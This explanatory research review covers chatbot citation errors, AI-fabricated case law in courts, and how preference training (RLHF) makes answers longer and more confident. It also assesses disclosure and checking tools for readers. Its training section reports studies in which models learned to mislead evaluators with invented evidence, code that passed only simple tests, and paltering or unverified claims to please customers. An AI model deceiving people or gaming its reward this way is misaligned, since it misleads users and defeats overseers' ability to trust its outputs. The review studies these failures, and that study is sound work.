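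In many research agents, one model summarises pages, another writes notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They traced errors through three such systems. Models that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences tested, while one that summarised all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62%.

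In Nvidia's system, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. In about 31% of the orchestrator's own errors, it wrote something that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a necessary reference or relying on a note that had none. So an unsupported citation in these reports more often came from lost references than from an invented fact.

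These percentages are approximate because a model categorized the sentences, and it agreed with human reviewers on 76% of 50 test sentences.

More searching can make a chatbot's citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of times two models could use their search tools from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models mixed up which facts came from which pages.

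The number of references in an answer seems to matter less than the amount of searching. Seo and colleagues found that answers with more citations misrepresented their sources slightly less often (28% compared with 35%), although those answers also used more unsuitable sources. So a long list of references doesn't by itself suggest that an answer misuses them.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and judges have missed invented case law in legal arguments, even though they know how to look up the cases and have every reason to.

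The Georgia Court of Appeals' *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) arose from a divorce. Nimat Shahid asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that she had been improperly notified of the proceedings through a published notice instead of in person. According to Freed (2025), her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request with a filing that cited fictitious cases. The judge denied the request in an order that cited two of them.

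The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) reports that a lawyer apparently drafted the court's order for the judge to sign, as is common in many state courts.

On appeal, Lynch's brief cited more nonexistent cases, including some that supposedly allowed a party to recover legal fees for an appeal. Legal AI Governance's *Shahid v. Esaam* reports that 11 of 15 citations were fabricated, while Mealey's *Georgia Court Imposes $2,500 Sanction After Fake Cites In Briefing* (2025) reports 12 fake ones. The appeals court threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It considered AI a possible source of the fake cases but did not establish which tool, if any, had produced them.

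The case shows that even a professional reader can mistake a correctly formatted citation for real authority. A legal citation consists of the parties' names, a volume, a page number and a year, so a reader has to look it up to tell whether it is genuine.

It is much weaker evidence that the fake cases persuaded the judge. Judges can decide first and then sign a draft from the winning side. If that happened here, the citations did not influence the decision.

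The case was also unusual at the time. The legal journalist Joe Patrice thought that lawyers and judges elsewhere had caught such errors before they did real harm (Karabin, 2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's author had never before seen a court point out that a judge had included such a citation.

Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not appear in the cited texts. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity. The errors came from the judges' own offices, so these cases show that staff failed to check the text rather than that one side persuaded the judges.

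Legal research tools can hallucinate even when they retrieve documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total had reached 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill, a software vendor, reports 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

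The database therefore grew by about five cases a day in 2026, at nearly the same pace before and after June. The 2025 decisions in the December count average fewer than two a day. Some of the increase may come from courts checking more carefully or Charlotin finding older decisions.

These numbers can't show how often a fake citation succeeds. In a description reproduced by beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says that the database does not cover all fake citations in court filings. If an invented case convinces a judge and nobody looks it up, it will not appear in the database.

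Researchers could estimate how many invented cases go unnoticed by looking up every citation in a random sample of court filings, though this wouldn't show how many of those cases changed a ruling. Biomedicine already has a count that doesn't rely on someone complaining. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study by Topaz and colleagues that covered about 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, or roughly one paper in 900.

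## Why models write long, convincing answers: ratings and training

Many chatbots write long, confident answers even when nobody has asked them to persuade. One likely reason is how companies train them. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to write the kind they chose. If people favour longer, surer-sounding answers and can't always tell whether they are right, the model will learn to write that way. Experiments with small models show that this training can make wrong answers more convincing, and some remedies have caused new problems.

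### How people rate longer answers

In the best-known comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors volunteer answers and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Health professionals who didn't know the source preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

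To see whether length explained this, Ayers and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the doctors' longer replies. The chatbot's share fell to 71.4% against doctors' replies above the median length, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. So length, or something that comes with it, made a difference. Even the longest quarter started at only about 62 words, so the chatbot might not have won at equal length.

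Longer replies can also deserve a better rating. When somebody asked about bleach splashed in an eye, the doctor replied that the person would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number of a poison helpline. The chatbot explained how to rinse the eye, for how long, and which symptoms needed urgent attention. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply. But the evaluators were also authors of the study, and they did not score accuracy separately, so the ratings can't show how often a fuller answer was more accurate.

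Patients' views may differ from those of professionals, so Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had 1,454 American adults each read one of 65 questions from the same set with a single reply. They randomly told each participant that either a doctor or a chatbot had written the reply. When participants believed a doctor had written it, trust averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale for the chatbot's replies and 3.12 for the doctors'. When they believed a chatbot had written it, the averages were 3.58 and 2.76. The chatbot's replies scored 0.82 points higher under either label, more than twice the 0.36-point effect of the label itself.

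Trained coders found the doctors' replies seemed much more rushed. The chatbot's replies were better structured, more reassuring and contained more medical information. Any of these features could have raised its ratings, and most require extra words.

Longer answers help only up to a point. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long). The doctors' answers averaged 2.4 and the chatbot's averaged 3.4, so the ideal length was somewhere in between.

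*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* also suggests diminishing returns from length. People were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, which averaged 254 characters, but the length of chatbot replies, which averaged 1,471 characters, had no clear relationship with satisfaction. The evidence is weak because chance could explain the difference between the two relationships (standardised coefficients of 0.23 and 0.10).

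Evaluators sometimes rate shorter replies higher. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, doctors outperformed ChatGPT with replies that had a median length of 77 words, compared with 186 for ChatGPT. However, the evaluators recognised almost every chatbot reply, so their opinion of chatbots may have affected their ratings.

### More confidence without better judgement

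People can trust a doubtful answer even when it is short. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians check 150 medical answers by GPT-3, an early model, and classed 44% of them as low in accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people judged some of these answers and some by doctors without knowing who had written them. They called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. The difference between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' could easily be due to chance.

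All three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length does not explain the result. Clearer writing might explain it, since participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors'. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may also have been acceptable, since an answer received that label even if three physicians said it might be accurate and the fourth said it was.

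Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model had answered an exam or trivia question correctly. Each answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A".

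Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still with a long one. But the explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would score 0.50, and the evidence favoured no real difference between the two conditions.

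The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers were useful, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, but readers did not see them. Readers trusted answers much less when the model wrote that it was not sure. They were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Leaving out a model's doubts therefore removes one of the few clues readers can use to judge its answers.

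Explanations can also fail to improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to decide, from short descriptions, whether students had passed a course or whether workers earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. All three kinds were about the same length.

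None of the explanations detectably changed how often people were right. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Extreme persuasion did not increase this further, and it made people slower to decide.

People followed the model more often but did not become more accurate, even though its predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. An exploratory analysis suggests that this is because they also followed more of its wrong predictions. To illustrate with invented figures, if an explanation made people follow correct predictions 3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 7 points more often, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and fall by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, leaving it unchanged.

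### How a preference for length enters a model

Companies use ratings like these to train chatbots, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people chose. This model is similar to the reward model built for persuasion, but it predicts preferences instead of changes in opinion. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

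Raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. Length is much easier to judge, so it can influence a choice even when the extra text adds little. In the Bradley-Terry formula used for the Search Arena votes, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on d, the difference between them. With a term for length, d becomes:

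d = (quality of A − quality of B) + γ × (length of A − length of B)

Here γ is the weight that raters give to length. If γ is zero, only quality matters.

Suppose two chatbots explain how a flight tax works. The short answer is better by 0.3 units of quality, but the long answer is two standard deviations longer, and γ is 0.33, the weight that length had in Search Arena. For the long answer, d = −0.3 + 0.33 × 2 = 0.36, so it wins 59% of comparisons. If raters ignored length, it would win only 43%. (The quality and length figures are invented.)

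Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes use this approach, called style control, to correct for length and formatting. They estimate γ from all the votes and then rank the chatbots without the length term. If longer answers really are better, the correction can go too far by also removing some of the credit they deserve for quality.

The same ambiguity affects reward models. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons alone don't show which feature made people choose an answer. If the better answers in the training data were also longer, a reward model that scores length could predict the choices as well as one that scores quality. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two.

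The last step of training can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard solution, which for two possible answers comes to:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(difference in reward / β)

β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot at first gives the long answer about the flight tax one time in five, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A reward model that has learned the raters' choices exactly scores the long answer 0.36 higher. If β is 0.1, the odds become 0.25 × e^3.6, or about 9 to 1. The chatbot now gives the long, slightly worse answer 90% of the time, although raters preferred it only 59% of the time. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.2), it would do so about 60% of the time.

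Training can make a model's answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average length of answers from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, from 1,171 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,343. A version that adjusted the reward for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the model's score for chat quality from 77.2 to 92.8. The researchers report that this version improved quality at least as much as the standard method did, so most of the added text was apparently unnecessary.

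Preference training probably does not fully explain the style of persuasive chatbots. In the British study of 19 models, the same models made far more claims when told to use facts, so instructions matter too. The topic may also affect how readily a model fills a long answer with evidence, since GPT-4 supplied many facts against conspiracy theories without being asked.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

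A model may also learn to win approval for wrong answers, which is a more serious risk than adding harmless text that mostly wastes readers' time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models of about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then.

In the reading task, the model received a long passage and a question, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Wen and colleagues trained it separately with two reward models. One was built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, the model earned a reward when its code passed two simple tests, which imitated how people usually check a program.

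The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with bonuses for correct judgments. The table shows how often these judges approved the model's work, and how often they accepted its answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
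|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, so the higher approval came mostly from people accepting more wrong answers. Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard as before, since they used the full time on the reading task and slightly more time than before on the programs.

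The reading model had invented evidence before the training too, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After the training, the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. Its arguments also became more consistent. Earlier versions had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

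The evaluators had little chance to check such evidence. They had three minutes, but a passage contained about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take a typical reader about 15 minutes. They would presumably have rejected more wrong answers with more time, although Wen and colleagues did not test this. People who rate chatbots for training, or vote on them for fun, may not spend any longer.

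*Machine Bullshit* reports a similar experiment in a simulated shop. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training them to satisfy customers. In each test, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it did not, or no information either way.

Before training, the assistant claimed in 20.9% of cases that the product had the feature when it had no information either way. After training, it did so in 84.5% of cases. When it had information that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its advice to customers no longer reflected the truth, but the training had not made the model much more confused about the facts, as its answers to separate multiple-choice questions were still largely accurate.

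Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, also became more harmful. Before the training, it was associated with a loss of 0.49 points on the researchers' measure of how well customers chose, and afterwards with a loss of 0.89. The loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed, so paltering became the most harmful behavior the researchers measured.

The shop setup rewarded misleading answers unusually strongly, because customers rated the model on how satisfied they felt straight after the conversation. On two broader sets of questions, the same training increased paltering, unverified claims, vague wording and empty rhetoric by only about 4% to 10%. A language model labelled the answers, and human raters often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

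Both studies show that a model can mislead people in this way without being told to, when its reward depends on approval from people who can't check its answers. Neither shows how often today's largest models do this.

### Whether the remedies hold

Developers have known about the preference for length for years, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how often five reward models chose the right answer over a wrong one on school mathematics problems. The right answer was either an ordinary length, about 171 words, or padded to about 477. A reward model unaffected by length would choose the right answer equally often at both lengths.

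An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the right answer when answers were of ordinary length, but it usually chose the right answer when that answer was padded, which suggests that it was rewarding the padding. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, chose the right answer less often when it was padded, and so sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Training a chatbot against one of these newer models would do little to encourage long answers.

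All five still rewarded confidence. They rated a wrong answer stated directly above the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". They also chose correct answers less often when those contained such a phrase, which lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training chatbots to score well with them would therefore discourage the expressions of doubt that helped readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

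Lamparth and colleagues show how a remedy for length can make this worse. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted a penalty from each answer's reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ set to 8, a 300-token answer loses 24 points and a 200-token answer loses 16, so the longer answer must score 8 points higher before the penalty to make up the difference. The researchers ran the training four times at each penalty strength.

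| | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that it stated more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate, though accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues think training began to favor confidence instead of length, because the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words, and the reward model already gave direct answers higher scores. They call this reward bias substitution.

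That explanation fits the higher confidence better than it fits the 15-point drop in accuracy, which may have other causes, such as the model having less room to work out an answer. The model was very small, and a larger one might shorten its answers without losing as much accuracy. Still, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

This problem affects research on remedies in general. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works and found that none reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers, but training pushes a chatbot toward whatever answers score highest, and these may be unlike any in the set. The researchers prove that no score calculated only from fixed answers can always distinguish a bias that has been removed from one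 that has moved.

They retested one remedy that had nearly eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length, reducing it from an average of 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same question, all four newer reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers on a set of general requests and to longer ones on mathematics problems. Neither preference was visible in the overall correlation. They also re-examined the method of Fein and colleagues, which finds the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes long answers from short ones and removes it. The method improved the answers chosen with four of the five reward models, but quality fell in at least one test.

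Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a model with the corrected reward, or using the reward to choose among many answers, and then measuring the resulting answers. At a minimum, developers should report length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. This would catch the failure of the length penalty, though a bias could still move to a feature that nobody was measuring.

Rewarding correct answers avoids part of the problem. When Wen and colleagues replaced a reward that imitated human judgement with one for correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. But this method requires a known right answer for every training question, and a question such as whether Britain should raise its pension age doesn't have one.

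Developers could instead use an automated fact-checker to score the individual claims in an argument. But rewarding a model for the share of its claims that are accurate could lead it to make a few safe claims and leave out anything inconvenient, while rewarding it for the number of accurate claims would encourage it to write even more.

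## Whether disclosure and checking tools make readers more careful

Even if companies train their models well, a campaign that wants to mislead people can choose one that suits it, so readers may have to protect themselves. Researchers have tested whether it helps to tell readers that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, or to give them a tool for checking its answers. In a British experiment, disclosure halved a chatbot's effect on opinions, even though nearly all the chatbot's claims were accurate. In an experiment with false health advice, a checking tool reduced trust only among the people who used it.

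### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment from the week before, which tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive and whether disclosing its purpose reduces its persuasiveness more. The researchers had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot, and presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign.

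The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a note that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. Participants in this group had to stay on the card's page for ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message during the conversation.

The third group saw the same card with a highlighted warning that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of its instructions and disclosed that it had been told not to admit what it was doing. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adjust its arguments to the group.

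| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and persuasive intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average rise in support for the policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Claims per conversation | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Used an explicit phrase of disagreement | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made almost no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In the control group, 30% remembered seeing a label that wasn't there. Also disclosing the intent to persuade reduced the rise in support by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw this disclosure read slightly more claims than the others, but their support rose half as much, so the effect of a given number of claims depends on what readers believe about the speaker.

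The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People may have reacted more to the admission that the chatbot was hiding its purpose than to the purpose itself. Some may also have been reluctant to report a change of mind once they had been warned that somebody wanted to change it.

### More scrutiny or more distrust?

Learning of the intent, as well as seeing the AI label, seems to have made people more critical of the chatbot. Compared with people who saw only the label, they agreed more strongly, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, that they had looked for flaws and argued against the chatbot in their heads. They also found the conversation more manipulative, felt colder towards the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, but they were not significantly angrier.

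People reported their scrutiny after rating the policy, so someone who had not changed their mind may have assumed they had been looking for flaws. The phrases they used to disagree in the chat are better evidence, because they wrote them during the conversation.

But more scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve readers' judgement. The disclosure mainly weakened the effect of accurate claims. Automated checking found no inaccurate claims in three quarters of the conversations that contained claims, so most readers had no false claim to catch, and spotting falsehoods can't explain most of the lost persuasion.

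It may still be sensible for readers who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them to discount even its true claims. Suppose ten studies have examined whether a flight tax cuts emissions, and a chatbot cites three that found that it does. If it had picked the three at random, they would be useful evidence, because the chance of drawing three favourable studies is 47% if eight of the ten are favourable, but only 8% if five are. A chatbot instructed to persuade would cite three favourable studies in either case, so the reader learns very little about the other seven from its choice.

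To find out whether disclosure improves readers' judgement, researchers would also need to vary the accuracy of the claims. If disclosure made readers more discerning, it would reduce the persuasiveness of false claims more than that of true ones. This experiment had only 83 conversations with accuracy below 80%, or roughly 28 per group, which is too few for a useful comparison.

Distrust doesn't reliably protect people from false material either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people, that tested a warning about AI-generated information. The warning lowered people's general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article, whereas debunking the article afterwards did.

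A general warning to be careful may also achieve little. Jones and colleagues told students that their adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. In the first experiment, some students then saw the chatbot give four wrong answers in a row, with the correct answer shown each time. On the next question, 61% still adopted its position, compared with the roughly 40% expected by chance. Every student received the warning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the warning helped.

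Those students did notice that the chatbot was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). So even readers who notice a chatbot's mistakes may need a disclosure to learn its purpose.

### Why disclosure made less difference to conspiracy beliefs

In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, telling people the chatbot's aim did not detectably change how much it persuaded them. The estimated effect was a loss of 1.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5.

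The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In the British experiment, the interval puts the rise 35% to 73% below the control group's. In the conspiracy experiment, a reduction of up to 56% is possible, so a reduction of about 40% would fit both results. The debate condition makes this less likely, because participants there also learned that the AI would try to persuade them, and the interval allows for a reduction of no more than a third.

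If the difference is real, the wording could explain it. Costello and colleagues added one sentence to instructions that still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". The British participants had to look at a prominent warning for ten seconds, were told that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, and saw a reminder throughout the conversation.

The apparent sponsor also differed. A campaign has an obvious reason to leave out inconvenient facts, while participants in the conspiracy experiment thought they were helping researchers study how people and AI discuss complicated topics.

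The kind of question may matter as well. Knowing a chatbot's motive gives people little reason to reject a specific, checkable fact that removes their reason for believing in a conspiracy, but more reason to doubt a case for a policy, which depends heavily on which costs and benefits the chatbot includes. An experiment that used the same disclosure for both kinds of question would separate these explanations.

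### Arguing less with a machine

People may normally put up less resistance to an AI than to a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes joint experiments with S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI.

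People who thought their partner was an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino argues that this matters because defending an opinion makes people think of more reasons to keep it.

Participants in pilot studies rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as fixed. They may therefore have seen little point in arguing with it. The AI's persuasive advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a one-way message instead of having a conversation. These results support the explanation, since the first two changes gave participants a reason to argue and the third removed their chance to do so.

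Other evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* also describes an experiment mentioned earlier, in which a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally well whether people thought it was an AI or a human. Reason describes a debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its view. But they were guessing, and an unusually good argument may have led some of them to conclude that a machine wrote it.

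The AI label in the British experiment doesn't test Tomaino's finding, because nearly everyone there already knew they were talking to an AI. But the finding could apply to the contest with debaters, where participants rated the short, slow chatbots as more human than the unrestricted ones. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, those chatbots may have lost some of their persuasiveness because participants resisted them more, rather than because they gave less information.

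Encouraging people to argue back would be easy, but it could make them resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Arguing with a chatbot is also a poor way to check its facts. MIT Sloan reports that when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answer to a business case, its replies argued harder for that answer, and recommends checking answers outside the chat.

### A button for checking health advice

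Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a verification tool with 477 people. Participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each chose one question from a list and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

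Liao and Sundar randomly varied how conversational the assistant was. Each participant also got either no tool, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they could press to check the answer, or a button they had to press before continuing. Each of the eight combinations had about 60 people.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think this style made people less likely to see the assistant as a mere machine, incapable of judgement or of detecting emotions. In an earlier conference paper on the experiment, they instead emphasised the feeling of being with somebody, so the reason for the effect is less certain than the effect itself.

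Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, likewise found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers.

When checking was optional, nearly half of people did it. Those who pressed a button trusted the assistant less and were less likely to accept the false claim. Trust did not fall among those who ignored the optional button, and the warning icon was not enough by itself. McVerry reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

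People who choose to check may already be more suspicious than those who don't, which could explain part of the difference between them. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone assigned to it had to check. But every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether checking would have preserved trust in a true answer.

Nearly half of the participants pressed the button, far more than the share of people who usually open a chatbot's references. The participants had only one answer to consider and a button for checking it, and they thought they were testing a product. Fewer people would probably press the button for every answer in a long conversation.

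Yazan and colleagues found that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, so the average rate of checking may not show how many people never check. Suppose a chatbot makes ten false claims. If everyone checks half of them at random, each person will catch about five. If half the people check everything and the rest check nothing, the average is the same, but half the readers catch none.

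### The cost of checking

The unrestricted chatbots in the contest with debaters made about 37 claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. At one minute per claim, a reader would need 37 minutes to check them all, more than two and a half times the length of the conversation. The chatbot wrote a reply with five or six claims in under a second, and checking it would take the reader five or six minutes. A claim that rests on a scientific paper would probably take longer than a minute to check.

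Asking readers to check everything will therefore fail against long factual messages, even with readers willing to make some effort. Readers also can't save time by checking only what sounds false, because participants in that contest could barely tell how accurate their partner was.

They could check a random sample instead. If a share *a* of the claims is accurate, the chance that *k* checks will turn up at least one false claim is roughly:

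chance = 1 − a^k

The table applies this to three accuracy rates from the British studies, assuming that the reader judges each checked claim correctly.

| Accuracy rate | Chance of finding a false claim in 5 checks | In 10 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (GPT-4o of March 2025, information prompt) | 91% | 99% |
| 81% (average in the study of 19 models) | 65% | 88% |
| 95.7% (GPT-5.6 Terra, disclosure experiment) | 20% | 36% |

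Five minutes of checking would usually show that a very inaccurate chatbot is unreliable, but not which of its unchecked claims are false. A reader with only a minute might do better to check the claim that did most to change their mind. Neither approach would catch a chatbot that misleads people with true statements.

Software could check every claim in much less time than a person. In the disclosure experiment, the researchers ran automated checks on 12,681 claims in one day. A person checking one claim a minute would have needed 211 hours.

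Automatic checks also make errors, and these matter most when the chatbot is accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. In a conversation with 37 claims, 95.7% of them accurate, it would on average flag 1.4 false claims and 1.8 true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. If only 62% of the claims were accurate, it would flag about 12.7 false claims and 1.1 true ones.

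Liao and Sundar's warning icon failed, but an automatic tool could report a specific problem, such as that the trial cited for ginger does not exist. People might take that more seriously than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. A second opinion from software may help, since people who consulted additional AI sources in Yazan and colleagues' study gave more accurate answers. But they may simply have been more careful, and two models can make the same mistake.

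Readers would probably have to keep using a checking tool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot made people believe less misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to judge claims on their own.

Who controls the tool also matters. A company could check its chatbot's claims before anyone sees them, which would take readers no time. A campaign that wanted to mislead people would not do this, so its readers would need a checker in their own browser or phone that the campaign could not switch off.
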